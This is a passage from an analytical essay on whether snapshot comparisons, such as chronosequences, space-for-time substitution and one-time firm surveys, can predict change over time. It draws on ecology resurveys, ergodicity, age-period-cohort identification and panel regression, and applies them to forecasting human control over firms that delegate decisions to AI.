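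Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, compared windows with a true ensemble. The simulation pushed a simple noisy system past its tipping point 10,000 times. Across the runs, the variance shot up and the autocorrelation climbed towards 1 just before the system tipped. Lohmann then estimated both statistics within each run, using a sliding window, and averaged the results. The increases were far smaller, even after Lohmann subtracted the exact underlying trend, and smaller still when the trend had to be estimated within each window. (The ensemble had problems of its own. Conditions changed so fast that its warning came only after the system had passed the point at which its old state ceased to exist.)

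This partly supports using snapshots. Lohmann notes that spatial data can improve early warnings for a given length of record because they need no windows or detrending, provided that the locations are sufficiently independent of each other. But the 10,000 runs all obeyed one equation under the same changing conditions, so the spread across them at any moment reflected only the system's response to noise. The spread across four hundred firms would also reflect differences in their usual levels, as it did for the people in the exercise example. Many of the firms might also buy the same AI model from the same vendor, in which case one bad update would hit them together.

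Another way out is to drop stationarity and model the change itself. Molenaar points out that newer versions of the models used for single individuals allow their parameters to vary over time. The model that Boettiger and Hastings fitted to a system approaching collapse works on this principle. It contains a quantity r that determines how far the system is from its threshold, and assumes that r falls at a constant rate k:

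r(t) = r(0) − k·t

The rival model sets k = 0, which means nothing is changing. Comparing the two models detected far more collapses than rising variance did. Lohmann objects that fitting such a model hides the large uncertainty about whether its form and the assumed course of the change are right.

Applied consistently, then, the strict position rules out moving windows as well as snapshots, and leaves only models of change whose form the researcher has to assume. Critics who accept approximately stationary windows accept a condition weaker than ergodicity within a unit. They would need a further argument for rejecting every approximation across units.

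## The conditional case: what a snapshot can show and what must be added

Fisher and colleagues found in 2018 tests that people differ from one another, and concluded that group results carry over to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried (2019) replied in a short letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. They agree that psychological data are rarely ergodic and dispute only that ergodicity is necessary. A weaker condition is often enough for a researcher who needs only one particular average across units to match the corresponding average over time.

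Adolf and Fried describe a continuum between ergodic and non-ergodic processes. Many processes become ergodic once the researcher controls for whatever makes the units differ or change, which they call "conditional equivalence". In the previous section's exercise example, half the people averaged 20 minutes a day and half averaged 60, which inflated the variance across people. A researcher who knows which half each person belongs to can use a single day's data to compute the variance within each half, and this gives each person's own variance of 100.

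Adolf and Fried concede that how many differences a researcher must control for depends on the phenomenon, the population and the time span, and that the result may stop being meaningful. Controlling for everything peculiar to each person would leave groups of one.

Sometimes one statistic carries over to individuals even though the researcher doesn't know the groups. Suppose an exercise programme adds 5 minutes to everyone's day, and researchers give it to a randomly chosen half of the population. Both halves contain about as many 20-minute people as 60-minute people, so the difference between their means on a single day is about 5 minutes, which is also the change in each person. The overall mean and variance still don't describe any individual. Doctors rely on this reasoning when they prescribe a drug because it beat a placebo in a trial. But a trial gives only the average effect, and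 only if that effect is stable over time. If the exercise programme added 15 minutes for half the people and took away 5 from the rest, the trial would still show a gain of 5 minutes.

Nobody has assigned firms at random to delegate 20% or 60% of their decisions, so the analyst has to identify the relevant differences and control for them.

### Cause and lag

Uncommon Ground (2018), a biology blog at the University of Connecticut, said that space-for-time substitution can fail in ecology for the same reason Fisher's paper describes. Ecologists have since tried to specify what the method requires. Lovell, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Space-for-time substitutions in climate change ecology and evolution*, group its limitations under causality (whether the difference in climate between places produces the biological difference between them) and transferability (whether the relation across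 places also holds over time). Evans, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering space-for-time substitution in climate change ecology*, turn these into the conditions that the gradient must cause the outcome and the response must not lag behind the change in the gradient.

Evans and colleagues allow a weaker version of the first condition, in which climate may stand in for other causes as long as its correlation with them stays the same in future. Similarly, a survey of firms could give correct forecasts even if delegation had no effect on how fast firms correct errors. Suppose differences in speed come entirely from good engineers, and today's heavy delegators have more of them. Firms that delegate more will come to correct errors as fast as the heavy delegators do if they also hire good engineers in the same proportion. The correlation between delegation and good engineers would probably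 break down once such engineers ran short. Evans and colleagues expect both versions of the condition to fail often.

The second condition matters because, as the comparison of forest biomass suggested, differences between places include slow adjustments that short records miss. A tree can adjust its physiology within a season, but better-adapted trees may take many generations to evolve or arrive. Evans and colleagues give the example of forest productivity. Comparing places suggests that warming will raise it, but tree-ring records suggest that warming will lower it across much of the temperate and boreal zones. Both could be right if productivity falls in the near term and rises once the slow processes catch up. But the forest may not recover, because the interim damage can be permanent or nearly so.

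Firms that delegate 60% of their decisions today may have spent years writing audit routines and training people to use them. A firm that goes from 20% to 60% in one year has had no time for that, and the survey contains no firm in its position. A comparison of firms that have already adjusted is therefore the wrong evidence for whether people would irreversibly lose control during the transition.

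Wildlife communities can lag far behind a changing climate. Lovell and colleagues cite measurements by Devictor and colleagues from Europe over 18 years. The rise in temperature was equivalent to a northward shift in climate of 249 km, but the changes in bird and butterfly communities were equivalent to northward shifts of only 37 km and 114 km, respectively.

A lag does not always spoil the forecast. Write f(x) for the state that a unit would eventually reach if its gradient stayed at x, and suppose that every unit trails this state by the same amount L:

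y = f(x) − L

The difference between two units is f(x₂) − f(x₁), because the lag L is the same for both and cancels. One unit that moves from x₁ to x₂ changes by the same amount if it still trails by L at the end. As Lovell and colleagues point out, a constant lag therefore does not affect the predicted change. If the lag grows from L to L′, the forecast is wrong by L′ − L, and a lag is likely to grow when the change accelerates. A constant lag seems doubtful for AI, since late adopters can buy in a month what early adopters built over years.

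### A roadmap for checking

Evans and colleagues arrange the checks as a series of questions that lead to four paths, in order of effort:

1. The researcher judges, from general knowledge of the system, whether the two conditions hold. Lags matter less if the forecast reaches far enough ahead for the slow processes to finish. If the conditions clearly hold, substitution can go ahead.
2. If they don't, but the researcher can't afford more work, the forecast should come with bounds from contrasting scenarios. For a species whose range may shift, one scenario lets it spread without limit and the other doesn't let it spread at all.
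3. If the researcher can do more and other data exist, such as time series or experiments, they should compare the effect across places with the effect over time. Agreement between the two greatly reduces the uncertainty.
4. If no such data exist, someone has to collect them, above all on how fast the lagging processes run.

On the third and fourth paths, researchers should also test forecasts on data not used to build the model and consider alternatives to regression across places.

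An analyst with a single survey can follow only the first two paths. The first probably fails for firms. The second would mean publishing two forecasts, one in which firms' safeguards adjust to delegation immediately and one in which they never adjust. If correction gets faster in one forecast and slower in the other, the survey supports neither a warning nor a reassurance.

Lovell and colleagues distinguish two easily confused kinds of validation. Spatial validation tests whether a relation found in some places also holds in others, which helps to show that it is causal. Space-time equivalence validation compares the relation across places with change over time. They found little validation of either kind, and most of it was spatial. An analyst who fitted a model to 200 firms and correctly predicted another 200 from the same survey would have done a spatial validation, but the model could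 still be wrong about the future of all 400.

### Why one snapshot cannot separate stage from cohort

A single survey has a more basic limit, which no amount of data on that date can remove. Measure a firm's stage as the number of years since it began delegating to AI. Then

stage = calendar date − entry date

A firm is at stage 4 in 2026 if and only if it began in 2022. Sociologists know this identity as age = period − cohort. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, review more than a century of attempts to separate the effects of age, period and cohort despite it.

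Write s for the stage, t for the calendar date and e for the entry date, and suppose that the time a firm needs to reverse an AI error is

y = m + α·s + π·t + γ·e

Here m is a constant. The stage effect α is what one more year of delegating does to the firm. The period effect π is what each calendar year does to all firms alike, for instance because vendors release better tools. The cohort effect γ is the difference between firms that entered one year apart. Since e = t − s,

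y = m + (α − γ)·s + (π + γ)·t

In a snapshot, t is the same for every firm, so the last term is constant and the slope across firms is α − γ. If this slope is −1 hour per year, delegating may make firms an hour faster each year (α = −1, γ = 0), or it may have no effect while each later cohort starts out an hour slower (α = 0, γ = 1). Both cases predict the same survey answer from every firm.

Following a single cohort has a related problem. Because e is fixed and t = e + s, the slope is α + π, which mixes the effect of delegating with the effect of whatever else changed over those years. Fosse and Winship stress that researchers are wrong to think either kind of data avoids the problem.

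Combining many cohorts over many years does not separate the three slopes either. Take any values of α, π and γ that fit the data, and pick any number ν. The values α + ν, π − ν and γ + ν change the prediction by

ν·s − ν·t + ν·e = ν·(s − t + e) = 0

so they fit exactly as well. According to *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, the problem remains even when researchers observe the whole population.

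But the proof concerns only straight-line effects. Fosse and Winship point out that researchers can still identify bends, or departures from a straight line. Suppose that correction times stay flat for three years after a firm starts delegating, then rise sharply in the fourth. In a single survey from 2026, the rise could also be peculiar to firms that started delegating in 2022. If surveys in 2027 and 2028 find the same fourth-year rise among firms that started in 2023 and 2024, neither the survey year nor the starting year can explain it. A threshold would appear as a bend, so researchers could find one this way if they had several surveys.

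The identity is exact only when stage is measured in years. If stage is the share of decisions delegated, two firms that started in the same year can be at 20% and 60%, so the analyst can compare firms within a cohort. But the firm at 60% increased delegation three times as fast, and whatever let it do so may also affect how quickly it corrects errors.

### What the crowding of units reveals about speed

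Cell biologists face a severe form of this problem because their methods for reading which genes are active in a single cell destroy the cell, so they can't measure the same cell twice this way. But a sample of bone marrow contains cells at every stage of becoming blood, and biologists use it to infer the path of a typical cell. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018) worked out what such a sample leaves undetermined in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*.

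They start from a rule of bookkeeping. The number of cells in any small region of states changes only because cells move in or out of the region, or because they enter or leave the population there. With a single dimension x and a population whose overall distribution is not changing, the rule becomes

d(c·v)/dx = R·c

For firms, x could be the share of decisions delegated. Then c(x) is the density of firms, the number per percentage point, and v(x) is their average speed in points per year. R(x) is the net rate at which firms join the population at that share, and it is negative where more leave than join. Firms might leave by going bankrupt, merging or giving up on AI. The product c·v is the flow, the number of firms that pass a given share each year. The analyst wants to find v from a survey that measures c.

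Suppose a survey finds 80 firms with delegation between 20% and 30% and 20 firms between 60% and 70%, so the density is 8 firms per point in the lower band and 2 in the upper one. If 40 firms a year start from zero and none leaves before 100%, then R is zero in between and the flow is 40 firms a year at every level. The speed is 40/8 = 5 points a year in the lower band and 40/2 = 20 in the upper one. Delegation seems to speed up fourfold, which an analyst might mistake for the kind of feedback loop that a warning should detect.

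Suppose instead that 30 of those 40 firms give up somewhere between 30% and 60%. The flow through the upper band is then 10 firms a year, so the speed there is 10/2 = 5 points a year, the same as in the lower band. The survey results are identical, but the firms are not speeding up. The direction is uncertain too. If new firms start out delegating 70% and gradually take decisions back, v is negative.

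Both calculations also assume a steady state, which is a poor assumption for a practice that is still spreading. If all firms gain 5 points a year, those now at 65% started eight years before those now at 25%. The survey would look the same if 10 firms a year started back then and 40 a year later. To rule this out, the analyst needs to know how the density is changing, which requires a second survey, though not necessarily of the same firms.

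Weinreb and colleagues list three further ambiguities:

- The speed v is a net average. It could be 5 because every firm gains 5 points a year, or because some gain 25 while as many others lose 15.
- Units that cycle regularly through a set of states can produce the same snapshot as units that fluctuate at random.
- Units that look alike may differ in some lasting way that nobody measured. For a cell, this could be its position in the tissue. For a firm, it could be the quality of its engineers.

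Weinreb and colleagues show that a snapshot is still useful if the missing facts can be supplied. They simulated cells that develop into one of two types, sampled 200 of them, and gave their method the correct entry and exit rates and the correct amount of randomness. The method's estimates of the cells' order in development and of their chances of becoming either type both had correlations above 0.96 with the true values. When the inputs were wrong by a factor of up to five, the method still ordered the cells well, with a correlation above 0.93, but it estimated their chances less reliably, with a correlation as low as 0.77. In another simulation, where the type a cell became depended on a cycle, the method could not predict the fates of cells still in the cycle and underestimated how long they stayed there.

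They also tried the method on 3,803 blood-forming cells from mice, using published research to estimate entry and exit. Its predictions of what the cells would become had a correlation of 0.91 with earlier laboratory results, excluding one group of cells for which the prediction contradicted the original experiment but agreed with newer ones. Klein, a co-author, later reported in *Lineage and state dynamics in stem cell differentiation* (2019) that comparing such inferences with the recorded ancestry of cells revealed failures as well as successes, and demonstrated that hidden variables exist. A review, *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* (2026), cautions that paths inferred from snapshots do not predict how cells respond to an intervention.

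The mouse result depended on favourable circumstances. Adult bone marrow replaces blood cells at a fairly steady rate, and researchers already knew roughly where cells enter and leave from decades of experiments. An analyst of firms would need comparable facts, such as how many firms start and stop delegating each year. Weinreb and colleagues also advise sampling one broad population with as few selection steps as possible, because each step adds an artificial entry or exit. An AI vendor's customer list adds both, since firms enter it when they sign a contract and leave it when they cancel, which may be just after something went wrong.

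### Three firms surveyed twice

A second survey of the same firms can add information but still leave questions open. In an invented example, firms A, B and C report the share of decisions they delegate to AI and the hours they need to reverse an AI error.

| Firm | Delegated, 2026 | Hours, 2026 | Delegated, 2027 | Hours, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10 | 30% | 12 |
| B | 40% | 7 | 50% | 9 |
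| C | 60% | 4 | 70% | 6 |

In 2026, firm C delegated 40 points more than firm A and needed 6 fewer hours, a slope of −0.15 hours per point. Given this snapshot, the analyst would expect firm A to need 8.5 hours once it delegated 30%. It needed 12 hours when it reached that level in 2027. Each firm delegated 10 points more in 2027 than in 2026 and needed 2 more hours, a slope of +0.2 hours per point.

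The slope across firms in 2027 is again exactly −0.15. If the analyst had surveyed anonymously both times, the second survey would have seemed to confirm the first. The added information comes from linking each firm's two answers.

Economists have long had a regression for separating the two slopes. CEMFI, a graduate school in Madrid, illustrates the problem in its lecture notes with an example from the economist Yair Mundlak. The notes relate a farm's output to its labour. Farmers know how good their soil is, and this affects how much labour they use, but the economist can't see the soil. A comparison between farms then mixes the effect of labour with that of soil. In 1978, Mundlak proposed adding each unit's average over time to the equation. *A New View on Panel Econometrics* (2015) also replaces the original variable with its deviation from that average, so that one regression gives both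 slopes:

y = k + W·(x − x̄) + B·x̄ + error

x is a firm's share in a given year, x̄ is the firm's average share over all years, and k is a constant. W is the within-unit slope and B is the between-unit slope, because x − x̄ varies only within a firm and x̄ varies only between firms. In the example, the average shares are 25, 45 and 65 and the average hours are 11, 8 and 5, so B = −6/40 = −0.15. Each firm's share is 5 points below its average in 2026 and 5 above it in 2027, and its hours are 1 below their average and then 1 above, so W = 1/5 = 0.2. With k = 14.75, the equation fits all six observations exactly.

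An ordinary regression of hours on share using all six observations would give a slope of −0.12, a weighted average of the two slopes, as in the typing survey. Data from two dates are therefore not enough if the regression ignores which firm each observation came from.

Mundlak's original version keeps both x and x̄ in the equation. As Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, explains, the coefficient on x̄ is then B − W, which is −0.35 here. A test of whether this coefficient is zero is therefore a test of whether the two slopes are equal, which is the comparison on the third path of the roadmap. Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, recommend the version with separate slopes because it is more general than the two standard models for such data.

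### Why a period effect remains possible

It is tempting to conclude that delegating 10 points more adds 2 hours. But all three firms delegated 10 points more in the same year, so the data fit two very different explanations:

- Delegation slows correction by 0.2 hours per point, and the year itself changed nothing. Firm C has always been better at correcting errors than firm A, for reasons unrelated to delegation.
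- Delegation speeds correction by 0.15 hours per point, as the snapshots suggested. Something else that happened during the year, such as a new generation of AI systems whose errors are harder to trace, added 3.5 hours at every firm. The extra 10 points took off 1.5 hours, which leaves a rise of 2.

The regression cannot choose between them. The deviation x − x̄ is −5 for every firm in 2026 and +5 for every firm in 2027, so it carries the same information as the date. The CEMFI notes give a formula for the within-unit slope with two dates that makes the difficulty plain:

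W = Cov(Δx, Δy) / Var(Δx)

Here Δx and Δy are each firm's changes in share and in hours. The formula allows for a shift common to all firms because it uses only differences between their changes. If every Δx is 10 points, the covariance and the variance are both zero, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined no matter how many firms are included.

Under either explanation, firm A will need 14 hours in 2028 if everything continues as before. Fosse and Winship note that such straight-line forecasts avoid the identification problem. An analyst can therefore use this evidence to warn that correction is getting slower, provided that the trend holds, without knowing which explanation is right. But an analyst who wants to advise firms to delegate less needs to know the cause, because under the second explanation this advice would make correction slower still.

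Outside knowledge can narrow the range. An analyst might be confident that the year's other changes did not slow correction, perhaps because the tools for reversing errors improved. The period effect would then be zero or negative, and the extra delegation would have to account for at least the full 2 hours. *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* develops this approach, in which researchers state such assumptions and derive bounds from them.

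A firm that did not change its share would help more. Suppose firm D delegated 40% in both years. If its time stayed at 7 hours, the year added nothing, and the formula gives a slope of 0.2. If its time rose to 10.5 hours, the year added 3.5, and the slope is −0.15. This works only if D was exposed to the same outside changes as the others and had no special reason for keeping its share constant. A firm that froze its use of AI after a serious failure, for example, would be a bad comparison. Randomization addresses this problem, as in a drug trial. A company that plans to extend AI to all its departments could draw lots to decide which ones go first, then compare the two groups before the rest follow.

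This kind of check needs many units, but not a long record. Suppose that 50 firms each delegate 10 points more while 50 others make no change, and that a firm's measured hours vary around their true level with a standard deviation of 2. Each firm's change then has a standard deviation of about 2.8, and the difference between the two groups' average changes has a standard error of about 0.57. A true effect of 2 hours would be easy to detect after one year, whereas estimating one firm's recovery rate with reasonable precision took almost 19 years.

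However, a survey after one year measures only the fast part of the response. If firms need three years to build safeguards around newly delegated decisions, the rise of 2 hours might later shrink or disappear. The analyst would have to survey the same firms a third time, after those safeguards should be in place.

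## Whether units follow the same path: chronosequences checked by resurveys

Ecologists can check a chronosequence by resurveying its sites years later. If the sequence was right, the young sites will have come to resemble the older ones. When the change is too slow for that, they can sometimes reconstruct a site's past from tree rings or from accumulated pollen and peat. Both methods record how individual sites changed, so they can test whether all the sites follow the same path.

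### Four textbook sequences

Johnson and Miyanishi gathered such checks for four sequences that introductory textbooks use to teach succession: sand dunes, ponds, land exposed by retreating glaciers, and old fields. They concluded that the evidence contradicts all four.

The dune ridges along the southern shore of Lake Michigan get older with distance from the water. In the textbook sequence, annual plants give way to grasses, then to cottonwoods, pines and oaks. But cottonwoods do not establish on dunes where the grass already grows. Their seedlings need damp sand close to the water table, so the cottonwoods on the second ridge began in wet hollows and kept growing as sand piled up around them. In 1958, an ecologist who had dated the dunes reported that dunes of the same age carried a wide range of vegetation. In a later planting experiment, red oak and white pine, which supposedly arrive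 late, could establish on young dunes with very little soil.

Ecologists interpreted the belts of vegetation around a pond, from floating plants near the middle to forest on the outside, as the stages by which the pond fills in and turns into forest. At Myrtle Lake in Minnesota, however, a reconstruction showed that the bog had spread outward while the water table rose, and the open water remained. Pollen records from British basins showed so many different transitions that the researcher who studied them could not pick out a preferred sequence.

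In a row of dune ponds at Miller Woods, near Lake Michigan, cattails dominate the oldest ponds because of a recent disturbance that affected some ponds more than others, not because of the ponds' age. Pollen from a 3,000-year-old pond showed that cattails had taken over only in the last 150 years, after people disturbed the area. Comparing the ponds by age alone would make cattails look like the last stage of a very slow process.

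On old fields in North Carolina, pines replace weeds and grasses within 10 to 15 years, and oaks and hickories replace the pines after 70 to 80. Pines were commonly present one year after farming stopped, and took longer to become dominant largely because they grow more slowly than weeds. The order was roughly right, but ecologists were wrong to suppose that each group prepared the ground for the next. The order was wrong as well in New Jersey, where researchers who have followed ten fields since 1958 did not find the grass stage that an earlier chronosequence had included.

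Johnson and Miyanishi picked these four chronosequences because they were famous, so they are not a random sample. Textbooks had also simplified some of them. Henry Cowles, who described the dunes in 1899, had already noted that windward and sheltered slopes followed different paths, so part of the evidence refutes the textbook diagram more than the original fieldwork. The failure of the sequence on land exposed by retreating glaciers is harder to explain away, because ecologists knew the age of each site and had a plausible mechanism.

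### The missing alder at Glacier Bay

The ice at Glacier Bay in Alaska has been retreating for more than two centuries, and visitors have mapped its edge since 1794. The land near the mouth of the bay emerged first, so a traveller going from the ice towards the sea passes from bare gravel to mature forest. Ecologists treat this sequence as the history of one site. Mosses and a mat-forming plant called *Dryas* come first, followed by willows. Alder forms thickets after about 50 years, then spruce grows up through the alder, and hemlock joins it.

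A 1955 soil study found more nitrogen at older sites with alder than at the youngest sites, which seemed to confirm that alder prepares the ground for spruce. But the study compared the same row of sites, so it relied on the same assumption as the sequence it supported. In an experiment published in 1994, researchers sowed spruce at sites of different ages, and the seeds germinated and survived no better under alder than on newly exposed ground.

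Fastie (1995), in *Causes and Ecosystem Consequences of Multiple Pathways of Primary Succession*, used tree rings to find out whether the oldest forests had ever been alder thickets. A spruce that starts among alders grows slowly in their shade, then speeds up once its top is clear of them, which leaves narrow rings followed by wide ones. Fastie examined 850 trees at 10 sites. Spruces at sites of intermediate age had this pattern, but those at the three oldest sites, which the ice left before 1840, did not. Spruce had also filled in much faster at those three sites. The oldest sites had never gone through the alder stage that was thought to be a necessary part of the sequence.

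The likely reason is how far the seeds had to travel. Johnson and Miyanishi report from Fastie's study that when the ice left, the three oldest sites were only 1.2 to 4.0 km from old forest containing spruce, while the younger sites were 7.5 to 34 km away. Spruce reached the nearby sites quickly, but plants whose seeds travel better, such as willow and alder, reached the distant sites first. Fastie found that distance explained up to 58% of the variation between sites in early spruce recruitment, and that differences in soil material could not account for the separate paths. The sites followed at least three paths, since black cottonwood became a dominant tree only at those that emerged after 1900.

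In the earlier formula y = f(s) + u, the term u includes distance from seed sources and has to average zero at every age. At Glacier Bay, u could not meet this condition because the ice retreated in one direction, which left the oldest sites closest to surviving forest.

The same confusion made soil nitrogen appear to build up and then decline. Some of the older sites have less nitrogen than younger ones because alder was never important there. Fastie (1994), in *Two centuries of primary succession at Glacier Bay, Alaska*, compared measurements from 1952 with new ones from the same places in 1989 and found no decline. Someone using the chronosequence as an early warning would have predicted a loss of fertility that did not happen.

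### A century on the same plots

William Cooper, whose work gave the textbooks their sequence, also set up permanent plots at Glacier Bay in 1916. Ecologists later lost track of them. In 2016, Buma, Bisbing and colleagues found eight of the nine again using Cooper's compass directions, old photographs and a metal detector (*A foundation of ecology rediscovered*, 2017). Erosion had destroyed the ninth. The ice had left these plots between 1879 and 1899. Land of that age elsewhere in the bay generally had conifer forest, but willow still dominated five of the eight plots, alder two and spruce only one.

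The willows had arrived early and then kept other plants out. The plot with spruce had the least willow for its first 50 years. *100 yr of primary succession highlights stochasticity and competition driving community establishment* (Buma, Bisbing and colleagues, 2019) also reports that most species arrived soon after the ice left and then remained stable for more than 50 years. It found no predictable order or timetable.

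The oldest of these plots are not the closest to a source of seed, so the effects of age and distance are easier to separate than at Fastie's sites. In the early surveys, the older plots had more plant cover, as Cooper expected, but over the last 50 years location has mattered more than age. A check after 20 years would probably have supported the idea that age governs how a site develops, but the check after 100 years did not. Eight small plots are weak evidence by themselves, as Buma and colleagues acknowledge, but their results are consistent with the tree-ring evidence that Glacier Bay has no single path.

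### Tests that the method passed

Other resurveys have given chronosequences more support. Foster and Tilman (2000), in *Dynamic and static views of succession*, returned to 19 old fields in Minnesota that ecologists had surveyed in 1983. They used the first survey to predict how each field would change over the next 14 years. Their predictions were accurate for many of the changes in how common each species was, but poor for changes in species richness. Older fields changed more slowly than younger ones. Foster and Tilman concluded that the chronosequence method is valid for basic patterns.

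In *Validating space‐for‐time substitution in a new‐growth coastal dune forest*, Rolo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) tested space-for-time substitution on South African land where forest was growing back after mining. Their seven sites had similar physical conditions and were between 1 and 24 years old in 2001. Surveys in 2005 and 2010 confirmed the predicted trends in richness, turnover and other properties, but not in species composition. The sites were unusually likely to follow the same path because they had all begun as mined ground under rehabilitation.

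The longest of the favourable tests comes from Oregon, where researchers tagged every tree in three plots of Douglas fir and checked each one every 5 to 10 years for a century. Harmon and Pabst (2015), in *Testing predictions of forest succession using long-term measurements*, used these records to show that chronosequences had predicted the fate of the first generation of trees well. The number of these trees fell exponentially, and the short-lived species vanished. Crowding caused a smaller share of deaths over time, and Douglas fir still made up most of the forest's biomass after 154 years.

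One failed prediction was that the forests would put on biomass more slowly as they aged. They kept growing at a roughly constant rate for the whole century. Douglas firs can live for many centuries, so the slowdown may still come. Its timing matters because governments count the carbon that growing forests absorb. According to *A meta-analysis of carbon losses and gains from tropical moist forest degradation* (2026), the default rates that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change supplies for regrowing tropical forests come from plots in forests of different ages. Three plots in Oregon cannot show that those rates are wrong, but they do show that a chronosequence can mispredict how fast a forest grows even when it correctly predicts which trees survive.

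In the Czech Republic, Řehounková, Tichý and Prach compared a chronosequence of abandoned fields with plots that ecologists had revisited since 1975. WILDCARD, the research project behind the study, reports that the two methods gave similar general patterns. Moderately moist fields became woodland within 25 to 30 years, while dry fields stayed mostly grass with scattered trees. A chronosequence that combined young dry fields with old moist ones would therefore wrongly suggest that the dry fields will become woodland.

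### A recovery that the snapshot hid

*Space‐for‐time substitution misleads projections of plant community and stand‐structure development after disturbance* (Kreyling, 2024) reports a resurvey of subalpine conifer forests after 20 years. The original survey compared patches that loggers had cleared at different dates. It suggested that clearing pushed the vegetation far from its old-growth state and that it did not start to recover within two decades. The resurvey, however, showed that the vegetation had begun to return to that state. Full recovery will probably take 100 to 200 years, and several forest-floor plants were still missing 50 years after clearing.

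An invented example shows how this can happen. Let 0 stand for old-growth vegetation and higher numbers for vegetation further from it. Suppose clearing left sites at 80 twenty years ago but leaves them at 60 today, and every site recovers by 1 point a year. The old clearings have now reached 60, where the new ones start, so a survey today shows no recovery. In another twenty years, the new clearings will be at 40. Kreyling blames changes in climate, in the available species and in forest management, any of which could make later clearings differ from earlier ones.

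This kind of false alarm would be a serious problem for an analyst who worries about irreversible loss of control. Firms that adopted AI three years ago might correct errors as slowly as this year's adopters, and so seem permanently stuck, even though each has improved since it started.

### Nearly 700,000 plots that someone visited once

The tests so far each cover a few sites. Midolo, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Six Decades of Losses and Gains in Alpha Diversity*, tried to reconstruct changes in plant richness across Europe from 698,692 plots, using one visit to each. The visits were spread between 1945 and 2023. The team trained a machine-learning model to predict the number of species from location, elevation, plot size, habitat and year. They could then predict a trend for a plot by changing the year while keeping its location fixed.

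This method uses neighbouring places at other dates to fill in what nobody recorded at a given plot. It is not a chronosequence, because the plots have no stage, or a snapshot, because the dates differ. The closest equivalent for AI would be a survey of different firms each year.

To check the model, Midolo and colleagues used 22,852 plots that botanists had visited at least twice, with a median of 15 years between the first and last visits. They trained the model on one randomly chosen visit to each plot, then compared the change it predicted with the change the botanists recorded. Its predictions explained 41% of the variation in the recorded changes (R² = 0.41, a correlation of 0.64). The model usually predicted the right direction of change but somewhat underestimated its size.

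That is a respectable result for a model trained without any plot's history. But when the team trained the model only on the other archive, which included no visits to the resurveyed plots, R² fell to 0.06 and the correlation was 0.23. They think this is partly because the two sets of plots lie in different places and cover different dates. If a team surveys 50 neighbouring meadows in 1980 and again in 2010, choosing one visit per meadow at random gives the model about 25 readings from each date. These readings show how the area changed, even though no meadow appears twice. Without such data, the model has to estimate the trend from plots further away.

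In the study's preprint, Midolo and colleagues caution that the method is better suited to estimating regional averages than to making forecasts for a single site. The estimated net change in species richness between 1960 and 2020 was only −2%, even though 15% of plots lost more than a fifth of their species and 19% gained more than a fifth.

### Which properties older sites predict

The resurveys do not simply confirm Walker and colleagues' list of properties that suit chronosequences.

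| Property | Walker and colleagues' rating | Prediction held | Prediction failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species richness | Well suited | Rolo and colleagues | Foster and Tilman |
| Composition and abundance | Poorly suited | Foster and Tilman (many species); Harmon and Pabst (main tree species) | Rolo and colleagues; Kreyling |
| Vegetation structure | Well suited | Harmon and Pabst (tree sizes, in part) | Kreyling |
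| Soil development | Well suited | None of these tests | Fastie (late fall in nitrogen) |

The Minnesota and South African tests had opposite results for species richness. This may be because the South African sites were regaining forest after mining, so their number of tree species could increase substantially. The Minnesota fields already had plenty of species, and their trend over 14 years may have been small compared with ordinary fluctuations. If so, a property's suitability depends on how much it is changing at the time and can't be determined from a general list.

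Soil on Cooper's plots did not develop uniformly either. Buma and colleagues found that nitrogen concentration rose with age, but soil depth, which ranged from under 7 cm to over 19 cm, had no relation to age. Glacier Bay has few plant species, which should have made its path easier to predict, but Buma and colleagues point out that it did not.

They did find one regularity. A measure called the effective number of species fell fairly consistently across the plots, whichever plant dominated. It is the number of equally common species that would give a plot the same diversity. Suppose that willow makes up 80% of the plants and 20 other species make up 1% each. The chance that two randomly chosen plants belong to the same species is

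0.8² + 20 × 0.01² = 0.642

and the effective number is 1/0.642, or about 1.6, although the plot has 21 species. Buma and colleagues take this as support for the idea that communities converge in their summary measures even when particular species do not. Richness is a summary measure too, though, and it failed in Minnesota.

Nobody knows what share of chronosequences would match resurveys. Kreyling calls direct comparisons with true time series surprisingly rare, and ecologists did not choose the sites for those comparisons at random. The mixed results do show that comparing sites of different ages is not always misleading, and that a chronosequence with favourable properties still needs to be checked.

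### How far to trust one resurvey

Resurveys have errors of their own, which most of these tests ignore. Suppose a field gains 0.1 species a year, while differences between good and bad years give the count a standard deviation of 3. Over 14 years the field gains 1.4 species, but the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2, so a single field provides almost no evidence of the trend. Averaging 19 fields cuts this standard deviation to about 1 if they fluctuate independently. Averaging helps much less if the same dry spring affects them all.

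In *Can we trust vegetation resurveys?*, Chytrý, Clark and colleagues (2026) tested how well a single resurvey captures long-term vegetation change. They used records from European grassland plots that botanists had surveyed many times, usually every year. From each record they took pairs of surveys to mimic an initial survey and one resurvey, then compared the change within each pair with the trend in the full record. The pairs reliably reflected long-term species turnover but were less reliable for trends in species richness. Accuracy generally improved with more resurveys and longer periods.

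The Minnesota result is therefore less certain, because Foster and Tilman had only one resurvey and the prediction that failed was about richness, the property for which a single resurvey is least reliable. The chronosequence may have been wrong, or the two survey years may have been unusual. The conclusion about Glacier Bay is more secure because tree rings record every year of a tree's growth and Cooper and his successors visited the plots repeatedly.

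In a Hungarian study, *Between‐year weather differences and long‐term environmental trends*, Erdős, Ónodi and colleagues (2024) traced a misleading trend to the weather. They surveyed 95 grassland plots in 2005 and 2022 and found fewer species per plot the second time. When they left out the spring annuals, short-lived plants that respond strongly to a particular year's weather, the decline in richness disappeared, as did an apparent shift towards plants of drier soils. A shift towards plants of warmer climates remained, which fits the rise in temperature over those years.

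Verheyen and colleagues (2018) found that human error also noticeably affects resurveys, because observers differ and don't always return to exactly the same spot. They urge particular caution when there are few plots. Such errors also limit how well any forecast can score. If only 70% of the variation in measured changes is real, a perfect forecast would have an R² of 0.7. Some of the 59% of variation left unexplained by the European model is therefore probably resurvey error, and the model may be more accurate than its score suggests.

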